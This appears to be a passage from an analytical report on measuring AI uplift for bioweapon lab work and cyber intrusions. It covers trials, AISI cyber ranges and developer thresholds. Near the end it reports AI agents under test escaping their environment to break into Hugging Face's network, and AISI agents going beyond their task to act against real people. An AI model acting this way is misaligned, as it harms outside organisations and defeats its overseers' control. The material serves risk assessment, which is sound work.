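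More than half of the internet group, who had neither a teacher nor AI, succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to avoid contamination and how to tell whether cells are healthy. The result is evidence against the strong claim that such skills take many months to acquire, although passing a set threshold in a well-equipped laboratory is easier than doing the work reliably.

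After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this type by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. These figures are for a hypothetical new task. For the core sequence itself, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which is more relevant to forecasts about making a complete virus.

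The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17, probably because it covers only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps. Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. A better measure is the probability that AI helped people get further through a task, which the researchers estimated at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

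Some of the early steps are also easy to pass. The first step in each task was to report having started it, and in three of the tasks the second was to request materials, whether or not they were the right ones. The researchers registered one intermediate milestone per task in advance. The AI group did better on three of these four milestones, but not significantly. On virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone.

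### Why the null result is weak

Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people. The specialists and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected many more finishers than there were. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group finished, so chance could greatly affect the comparison. If two more people in the AI group had finished and two fewer in the internet group, AI would have appeared to double the completion rate.

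A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. This trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a completion rate of 12.3% compared with the internet group's 6.6%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a rate of 17.4%.

Active Site's trial shows the same problem. Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 finishers, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a statistically significant result. If 12 had finished with AI, more than twice as many as in the internet group, a headline that "AI made no significant difference" would still have been accurate.

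The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one. A forecaster who thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds of completion or to have no effect should lower their probability of doubled odds from 50% to about 30% after seeing the observed counts. If the alternative to no effect was tripled odds, its probability should fall from 50% to about 14%.

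Of the 77 people in the trial who had AI, 73 failed to complete the core sequence. Allowing for chance, the true completion rate for people like them was probably between 2% and 13%. Models from mid-2025 therefore did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, regardless of how AI compared with the internet.

A trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting doubled odds from such a low baseline. Another option is to make the tasks easier or allow more time, but this conflicts with Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI. Active Site's core sequence met that requirement, but hardly anyone completed it with AI either. Trials with very hard tasks can detect large effects but tend to miss modest ones.

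### What the trial left out

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and they didn't have to obtain materials, set up infrastructure or avoid attracting attention. The tasks were also separate. Active Site supplied the DNA for virus production, so someone could succeed at that task after failing at cloning. The cloning task was simpler than much real cloning work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* therefore warns against concluding that participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole reverse-genetics project.

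Completing all three core tasks is therefore less than an end-to-end criterion normally requires. A trial that included the missing parts would almost certainly have had fewer finishers in both groups, but the ratio of finishers between the groups is harder to predict. AI might help more with planning and purchasing than with bench work, which would increase the uplift. But if wrong advice at one stage spoiled the next, people who relied on AI might lose their early advantage.

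Other restrictions probably made the tasks harder than they would be for a determined attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. But Active Site points out that its harmless virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza, which would make the tasks easier.

Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment, and a few people hardly used AI. More practice might have improved their results. However, neither using AI more nor uploading more images was associated with significantly better results at cell culture. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell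 culture, about the same as the 1.8 times associated with access to AI.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the view that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

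### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

Missing manual skill is only one possible reason for the low completion rate. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with the models, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In the main example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for a cloning task.

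The trial's data support this explanation for cloning, the only task on which the AI group had the lower success rate. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

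Cloning also seems to be where the AI group lost its advantage on the full sequence. Fourteen people with AI succeeded at virus production, but only four of them completed all three core tasks, compared with five of nine in the internet group. The other ten people in the AI group must not have completed cloning, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If better advice had helped five of those ten complete cloning, nine of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the sequence, or 12%. That would be nearly twice the internet group's rate, but the difference would still not be statistically significant.

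These findings count against the strongest form of the tacit-knowledge objection, which predicts that people will fail even with correct instructions. They don't show how many participants would have succeeded with correct instructions, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that hands-on experience matters a great deal. SecureBio also has a stake in the answer, since it produces the written tests whose practical value the trial put in doubt.

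The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a new model can correct wrong advice immediately, while practice at the bench takes time whichever model someone uses. In the illustration by Rodriguez and colleagues, a 2026 model recommends the correct fragments and method, and a chart shows the accuracy of advice rising since mid-2025. This is a good reason to expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift, particularly in cloning. However, the evidence covers only the advice, and a novice still has to ask for it, recognise that it is sound and carry it out. No published trial has yet given 2026 models to novices in a laboratory.

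### The UK findings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is more worrying. It reports that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as novices with only the internet, and that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. These findings and Active Site's result can both be right, though they seem to conflict.

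The first finding is about written protocols, which are graded as plans, and large gains in writing them are compatible with small gains in laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer in on-screen tasks by 4.16. Suppose that 5% of novices with the internet and 25% of novices with AI start with a feasible protocol, and one in five of those people can carry it out. Then 1% and 5% will finish the work. The ratio is still five, but in groups the size of Active Site's, about one person with the internet and four with AI would finish, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

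The advantage may also shrink over eight weeks, because a novice who starts with a poor protocol can watch videos, see what goes wrong and try again. AI would then save time at the beginning without greatly changing who eventually finishes. The trial's results fit this pattern, since people with AI tended to get further through the steps but were no more likely to complete the sequence. But a real attacker might give up after early failures, and a good start would then matter more than it did to volunteers paid by the hour.

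The institute's second finding is about what is possible and doesn't by itself show uplift. Active Site's trial also supports it, because four novices with AI completed a demanding sequence, but five completed the same sequence without AI. A question about whether "novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI" would resolve Yes on this evidence even if AI contributed nothing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists the institute's report among the few earlier sources of hands-on laboratory evidence, and describes those sources as having ten participants or fewer, covering a short period, or both. Active Site's trial is better evidence of how AI affects a long series of tasks, while the institute's result is more direct evidence of whether AI helps people write workable instructions. However, the institute's ratio of almost five could mean a rise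 from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would have very different implications for risk.

### One question, three endpoints

An endpoint is the outcome that a trial uses to judge success. The choice of endpoint can decide how a forecasting question resolves, even when everyone agrees about the data. Consider a question that leaves the endpoint open:

> *Invented question D.* Will a randomized trial published before 1 March 2026 show that novices with AI do better than novices with only the internet at the laboratory work involved in making a virus?

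Active Site published its paper on 18 February 2026, so the trial counts. Whether the answer is Yes depends on what "do better" means:

| Endpoint | Result | If any lead is enough | If the lead must be statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full core sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No | No |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without | Yes | No |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without | Yes | Yes, on the one-sided test that Active Site used |
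| Steps reached | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Yes | Depends on the task and the rule for combining tasks |

Completing the full sequence of tasks is the best of these endpoints for assessing risk, because failing at any one task would prevent someone from making the virus. It is also the least sensitive, so a null result could mean that AI doesn't help, that it helps only moderately, or that the tasks were too hard for anyone.

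A single task is more sensitive, but the question has to specify which task in advance. If a significant result on any one of five independent tasks is enough for a Yes, a trial has about a 23% chance of a Yes even when AI has no effect. The question should also specify whether to count everyone in the trial or only those who attended regularly. Counting everyone is safer because AI could affect who drops out, though almost equal numbers left the two groups in this trial.

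The number of steps participants reach is the most sensitive endpoint and the furthest from harm. It would be more informative if it counted only steps with a measured product, such as a correct sample, and ignored steps such as requesting materials. Otherwise, a model that encouraged people to start quickly with the wrong materials could be judged to provide uplift.

It would have been better to ask forecasters what percentage of each group would complete the full sequence, rather than a yes-or-no question. A second question could have covered the percentages for cell culture. Forecasters would then have been scored on how close they came to the actual rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, and the result would have been informative even without a significant difference between the groups. Someone who had predicted 40% for the AI group would have learned that they were badly wrong about how hard the work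 is.

The invented Question B, which requires a gap of at least 10 percentage points, needs a similar correction. If AI adds exactly 10 points, the measured gap will fall below 10 by chance about half the time, however large the trial is. A question writer who cares about a 10-point effect should set the threshold lower, perhaps at five points, and require a larger trial.

### Cost, timing and the case for regular trials

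Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote about it in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He concludes that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, and that finding staff who can run such a study is harder. The trial took four people more than a year.

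The comparison is fair for the first use of each method. After that, running a test on each new model costs very little, while each new trial needs new participants. Righetti replies that models surpass most tests within months, after which the tests can no longer show that a model is safely below expert level. This brings their annual cost closer to that of a trial. This argument applies to tests used to rule out danger, but not to the VCT's other use in comparing models.

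Righetti also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that letting participants use another model is easy once they are in the laboratory. This is true for measuring the effect of AI in general, but measuring each model separately requires more people. If Active Site had divided its AI group equally among three companies' models, each model would have had about 26 users, of whom perhaps one or two would have finished.

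Timing is a more serious problem. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a rigorous trial can take months. Four new frontier models appeared while this trial was running. Righetti therefore suggests running a trial about every six months rather than for every release, alongside the quicker tests, to check whether those tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

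Righetti's plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards only if it hasn't made the weights public. Righetti accepts that the plan also fails if the danger between trials would be intolerable. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because building and testing reliable filters can take months.

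If regular trials used the same tasks, researchers could also combine their internet groups to estimate much more precisely how many novices can complete the work without AI, which Righetti says was previously a major point of disagreement. With about 76 people in each group, six trials over three years would provide 456 controls. Each trial would still need a new internet group, since online resources and the people who volunteer will change. Combining the AI groups would be less useful, because each would have used different models.

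Righetti does not think trials should replace all other evidence. He says trials like this one may underestimate what people could do with a model after months of practice or with better tools built around it. They also cover only one kind of attacker. Studying whether AI helps experts develop something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol against which to judge success.

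Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. The important details for forecasters will be the models tested, the number of participants and the publication date. The first trial's results appeared almost eight months after participants began work, and preparation had taken much longer. A forecasting question about models released in 2027 should probably stay open until at least the end of 2028, and its writer should first check whether anyone has funding to run the trial.

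## Simulated and real network intrusions

Researchers can answer questions about hacking much sooner, because they can run a whole attack on a simulated network, reset it and repeat the attack the same week. The simulated network runs the same kinds of software as a company's network, so a model that breaks in has done much of what a real intruder would do. An intrusion also requires no manual skill, because an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and act on the results, enters the commands itself.

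All of this is legal if the network's owner agrees, whereas nobody could lawfully test a dangerous pathogen this way. Owners sometimes agree to tests on real systems too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let several models look for weaknesses in its own computing platform. For under £150 in model fees, one of them found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data.

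Repeating a test on a simulated network is cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run on AISI's best-known cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, ten attempts cost less than $1,000, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's laboratory trial. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the range, and the $85 covers testing the model without human participants.

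### Quizzes and single-skill challenges

The simplest knowledge proxies in cybersecurity are multiple-choice quizzes, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested models on both quizzes and practical exercises. The models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack opponents' machines while protecting their own. These were 2025 models, and the two tests don't share a common scale, so the size of the gap means little. But a forecaster could not have predicted the contest results from the quiz scores alone. The software connecting a model to its tools also changed contest results by a factor of up to 2.6.

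Capture-the-flag challenges are harder to classify. A model has to find a weakness in a target system, exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the "flag". This is real hacking, so it shows more than knowledge. Still, AISI groups these challenges with question sets, as automatically graded tests of knowledge and skills, because each one covers a particular skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started building ranges because such challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do.

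The newest models can solve most of these challenges. No model could complete AISI's expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that on every attempt GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in a suite of narrow challenges. AISI estimates that each of those six tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. The suite could no longer measure how much better the newest models were.

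### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

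The runs varied more than the averages suggest. If Mythos Preview's three complete runs count as 32 steps each, its other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average, so most of its lead came from the complete runs. Average steps rose steadily, but no run was complete until April, when the answer to a yes-or-no question about complete runs would have changed abruptly from No to Yes. Complete runs matter more for judging the risk of real attacks, but average steps give earlier warning.

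Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The number of attempts matters even more when a single success is enough for a Yes. A model that finishes 10% of the time has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, so if a question doesn't limit the attempts, its answer depends partly on how many AISI can afford to run. Real attackers can try again too, but a failed attempt on a real company may alert it.

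GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the narrow challenges but failed on the range in seven of ten attempts, probably in part because the range is longer. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 showed a similar gap, matching Opus 4.6 on the narrow challenges but only the older Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". Good results on separate skills therefore overstated how well these models could carry out a whole attack, as test scores did for laboratory work.

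A failed run doesn't show which skill the model lacked. AISI can't tell from its results whether a model stalled because a step was too hard or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts.

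### What the defences were

"The Last Ones" is an easy target. The model starts inside the network, and the designers planted the weaknesses it has to find. There are no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI called the network "weakly defended" in one post and "undefended" in another, so a resolver deciding whether an AI had beaten a "defended network" could find support for either answer.

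In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder range that it built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| | "The Last Ones" | Zero Energy |
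|---|---|---|
| Route through the network | The designers planted one | Nobody planted one |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Outside by design, but partly inside because of a setup error |
| Defences present | Very few | Single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic, software that guards each machine |
| Defences missing | Defenders, defensive software, any cost for raising alerts | Defenders and incident response, one of Windows' standard security features |
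| Best result | 6 of 10 runs | 12 of 12 runs |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 of 12. An unrelated fault cut the other run short. These counts are much more convincing than 3 in 10. A model with a 75% chance of finishing each run would finish all 12 only about 3% of the time.

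The setup error matters more than the number of runs. It let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, though the models still had no login details. AISI now describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". A question on whether an AI could take over a hardened network would probably resolve Yes. If the question specified "from outside the network", the resolver would have to decide whether the range builders' mistake counts as a weakness the model found or as help it should not have had. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

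Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network also differed from a real company's in having no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. The missing cloud services make it unusual, but it is probably harder to break into than many real networks because it has no neglected systems. The NCSC's Peter Haigh made a similar point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

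His caution is relevant to OpenAI's safety policy. A model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this criterion. But nobody responded to alerts on the range, so how far the result applies to the criterion depends on whether "hardened" describes only how a network is built or also how well people defend it.

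Other evidence suggests that the setup error does not fully explain the improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. On the easy challenges, Astra succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ranges can become saturated as quickly as tests. Experts took five months to design and build the Zero Energy range, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Fakti also reports that the model broke in within 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The lower figures presumably come from an unusually fast run. A question about whether an AI could do this for under $100 would resolve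 Yes based on that run but No based on the median.

### One model at 15% and at 56%

Ranges that take months to build are too few to show how results depend on the details of a task. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the building of ranges. It linked 239 known software weaknesses into attack chains of three machines each and placed the chains in simulated company networks. It kept a range only if an AI agent with instructions could complete the attack. The resulting set, RangeBench, contains 1,148 ranges based on 287 chains.

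Jiang and colleagues then gave four models one attempt at each range, without the instructions and with a limit of one hour. They repeated this with three amounts of information. The best of the four was Kimi-K3, and whether it could complete "at least half" of the ranges depends on what the question counts:

| What counts as success | Information supplied | Kimi-K3's success rate | At least half? |
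|---|---|---|---|
| First machine only | Known weaknesses and any logins needed | 73.8% | Yes |
| All three machines | Known weaknesses and any logins needed | 55.7% | Yes |
| All three machines | A map of the network | 20.1% | No |
| All three machines | An address and the objective | 15.4% | No |

The map added about 5 points and the list of weaknesses another 36. Finding out what to attack therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than carrying out the attack. The list may also have helped the models retrieve information about these weaknesses from their training data, since all the weaknesses are public.

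The 15.4% figure looks the most realistic because an attacker usually starts with something like the conditions in the last row, though real attackers aren't limited to one hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. The higher figure is useful because it shows how a model might do for someone who had already studied the target. A question writer has to pick one of these situations and describe it, because a question like "Will an AI complete most of RangeBench?" leaves the resolver to choose between figures 40 percentage points apart.

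Network size has a smaller effect. With full information, Kimi-K3 completed 60.8% of the ranges with about 7 visible machines and 50.2% of those with about 50. A question with a 55% threshold would therefore resolve Yes for Kimi-K3 on the small networks and No on the large ones. All four models lost roughly 10 percentage points, which was a sixth of Kimi-K3's successes but a third of those of the weakest model, GPT-5.6-Luna. A large company has thousands of machines, far more than Jiang and colleagues tested, so the trend is not a reliable guide to networks of that size.

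Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the attack chain. A question that resolves on "initial access" would therefore count many incomplete attacks. Attack models that multiply the probabilities of successive steps can use these figures, but RangeBench describes a narrow kind of attack, which exploits three known weaknesses in a fixed order, and does not mention active defenders. It is also a poor guide to what frontier AI can do, since Jiang and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview or Astra.

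GPT-5.6-Luna completed 23.5% of the ranges with full information, but this may understate its ability. Its median run lasted only 27 minutes, and refusals and early stopping counted as failures.

### People with AI against people without it

None of these results measures uplift, so AISI paid RAND to run a randomized trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were meant to represent expert hackers. Half could use AI models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

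Participants worked through three attack chains, presented as a series of questions. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. AI made no clear difference to how many people completed a whole chain, and almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

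A trial of this size could easily miss an 18-point gain, which would be important if real. Suppose 20% of 40 novices finished without AI and 38% of another 40 finished with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 37 points, which includes both no uplift and very large uplift. Detecting such a gain reliably would take about 100 novices per group. Too few people finished the harder chains, like Active Site's core sequence, for the results to show much about uplift.

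Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation or both. Active Site's participants with AI also tended to get further, but they didn't complete the whole sequence more often. In cyber, an early boost could also increase the number of successful attacks by leading many more people to begin, even if each beginner is no more likely to finish. A trial can't measure this effect because it recruits everyone in advance and tracks only what they do next.

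Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. If some weaker novices finished only because they had AI, and did so slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true benefit to any one person would be larger.

The trial tested the models with their normal refusals in place, whereas AISI tested the Astra models with safeguards off. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people, or one in five of the AI group, needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how much 2025 AI products helped people who had to work around any refusals they met.

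### From a model's success to an attacker's gain

The trial could find little uplift even though models completed whole attacks alone on the ranges, because its models were several months to a year older than Mythos Preview and its participants had to do much of the work themselves. A novice with a capable agent may only have to give it a target. If the agent can finish "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, a novice who knows how to start it might do almost as well, while the same novice without AI would almost certainly fail.

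AISI estimates that an expert could complete the range in 20 hours. If nine out of ten experts would succeed unaided, a model that succeeds 60% of the time doesn't by itself raise their success rate, though it could save them a lot of time and money. A range result is therefore evidence about the success rate with AI, p₁, but gives almost no information about the rate without it, p₀.

This step from model to attacker is shorter in cyber than in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. But an attacker still has to get hold of a model that will not refuse, find a way into the network and avoid defenders, who were absent from the ranges. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Open-weight models will remove some of these obstacles, and Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's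 during 2027.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026 AI agents also broke into real networks. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an AI that found previously unknown weaknesses, escaped its test environment and entered another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so its claim that this crossed a critical threshold deserves some caution, but the intrusion is not in dispute. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

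AISI reported its own incident in August. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and it resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

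Whether these cases would settle a forecasting question depends mainly on whether the question requires a human attacker:

> *Invented question E.* Before 31 December 2026, will an AI agent gain access to the live network of an organisation that had not agreed to be a target, without a person directing the individual steps? The question resolves Yes if the organisation or the agent's developer publicly confirms it.

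The Hugging Face case would resolve this question Yes. It would not resolve Yes a question about an attack by "criminals or a hostile state using AI", because nobody involved wanted to harm the company. If the question used the phrase "an AI cyberattack", the resolver would have to argue about intent. AISI's own case might not count under Question E either, because acting against real people is not the same as entering an organisation's network.

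The Hugging Face case provides evidence of capability that the ranges don't, because the network was real, with real users, and nobody had planted a route through it. One success refutes the claim that agents can only break into simulations. It doesn't show how often they would succeed, because failed attempts on other organisations may never become public. Miller, in *Cyber security*, points out that even under a British bill covering AI agents, companies would report such near misses only voluntarily.

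The case would not resolve a question about uplift to attackers, because there was no attacker for the agents to help and no comparison with what people could have done without AI. The agents also had the resources of a leading AI company, which most criminals lack. A forecaster can reasonably raise their estimate of what an attacker with the same agents could do, but uplift also depends on what that attacker could have done with existing tools or hired help.

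The incidents also make realistic tests harder to run. Internet access makes a test on a range more like a real attack, but it also gives agents a way to reach systems outside the range. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but may understate what a model could do with online information. A question that depends on a particular range should specify whether the agent has internet access, and its writer should allow for the chance that testing will stop for weeks after an incident.

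The most useful study of cyber uplift would combine RAND's design with AISI's ranges. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use either a current AI agent or the best tools without AI, have both groups attack the same network while staff respond to alerts, and count complete intrusions. If 2% of novices succeeded without AI and 20% with it, about 70 people in each group, fewer than in each half of RAND's trial, would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

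## Which attacker and which version of the model

RAND's cyber trial also shows that the answer to a question can depend on whose ability counts. On the easiest attack chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. A question that requires a gain of at least 10 points would resolve Yes for the novices and No for the technical group. If the question covered both groups together, the answer would depend on who was recruited, because the combined gain reaches 10 points only when novices make up at least 39% of the participants.

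The version of the model also matters. A question about "AI uplift" can have several defensible answers if it specifies neither the attacker nor the version.

### Who counts as a novice

Researchers use "novice" and "non-expert" for very different people. Half of Active Site's novices studied biological subjects, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the word for English graduates and programmers, and relied on self-reported experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 uses "non-expert" for chemists with doctorates, presumably because they had no background in weapons, and for attack-planning teams that each included a biologist with a doctorate and an operations expert.

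If a question asked whether AI helps "non-experts", a resolver who followed Anthropic's label would count ten chemists with doctorates as non-experts, but one who had Zhang and colleagues' English graduates in mind would not.

A novice in biology may be experienced with AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them. Anthropic gave each biologist in its crop disease exercise a partner who specialised in using AI, while Active Site's participants had only brief training. A criterion should therefore specify participants' experience with AI as well as their scientific training.

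### How developers' thresholds divide attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI both set two main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Crossing one is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and using it |
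| OpenAI's High | Novices | Creating a known threat |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and using a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists |
| OpenAI's Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model completing the whole process through connected equipment |

Each company's lower and higher thresholds differ in both the attacker's skill and the novelty of the weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly separates lowering barriers to existing capabilities from raising "the ceiling of harm" for sophisticated actors. Neither company's thresholds clearly cover a trained biologist who wants to make a known weapon. This gap is serious because such a person needs less help than a novice and doesn't have to invent anything.

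The last row of the table also includes a case with no human attacker to help. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to run more of a biological workflow on their own and cites early tests in which agents could choose and use some specialised biological software. If an agent did most of the work, the operator's training would matter less, and a comparison between novices and experts would show less about the risk.

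The wording of a threshold can change while a question is open. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". CB-2 later focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of changes to company documents. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy replaced that with a test of whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists, a change Anthropic calls a clarification.

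In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross CB-2. Both can be true because a model can speed up a team that already has specialists without being able to replace them. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 would probably improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon, but was too weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. It said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

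A question that used the older focus on assisting expert-backed teams would probably have resolved Yes on that evidence, while one that used version 3.3 resolved No. Even the older wording leaves some room for argument, since it referred to moderately resourced teams and Anthropic's statement was about well-resourced ones. Anyone who writes a question using a company's threshold should quote the text in full and specify whether later revisions count.

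In June Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5 passed the CB-1 threshold, but treated the model as if it had. The question "Will Anthropic find that the model has CB-1 capabilities?" could therefore resolve either way. "Will Anthropic apply its CB-1 safeguards?" is clearer, but applying them is a precaution and doesn't establish that novices gain anything. Part of the evidence for the precaution was that the model could save even specialists a lot of time, which isn't direct evidence about people with undergraduate degrees.

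### Novices are many, but experts are closer to success

The argument for measuring novices starts with the fact that they far outnumber people with advanced biological training. Even if malicious intent is equally rare in both groups, most people with such intent will be novices. If AI supplies the expertise they lack, it could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

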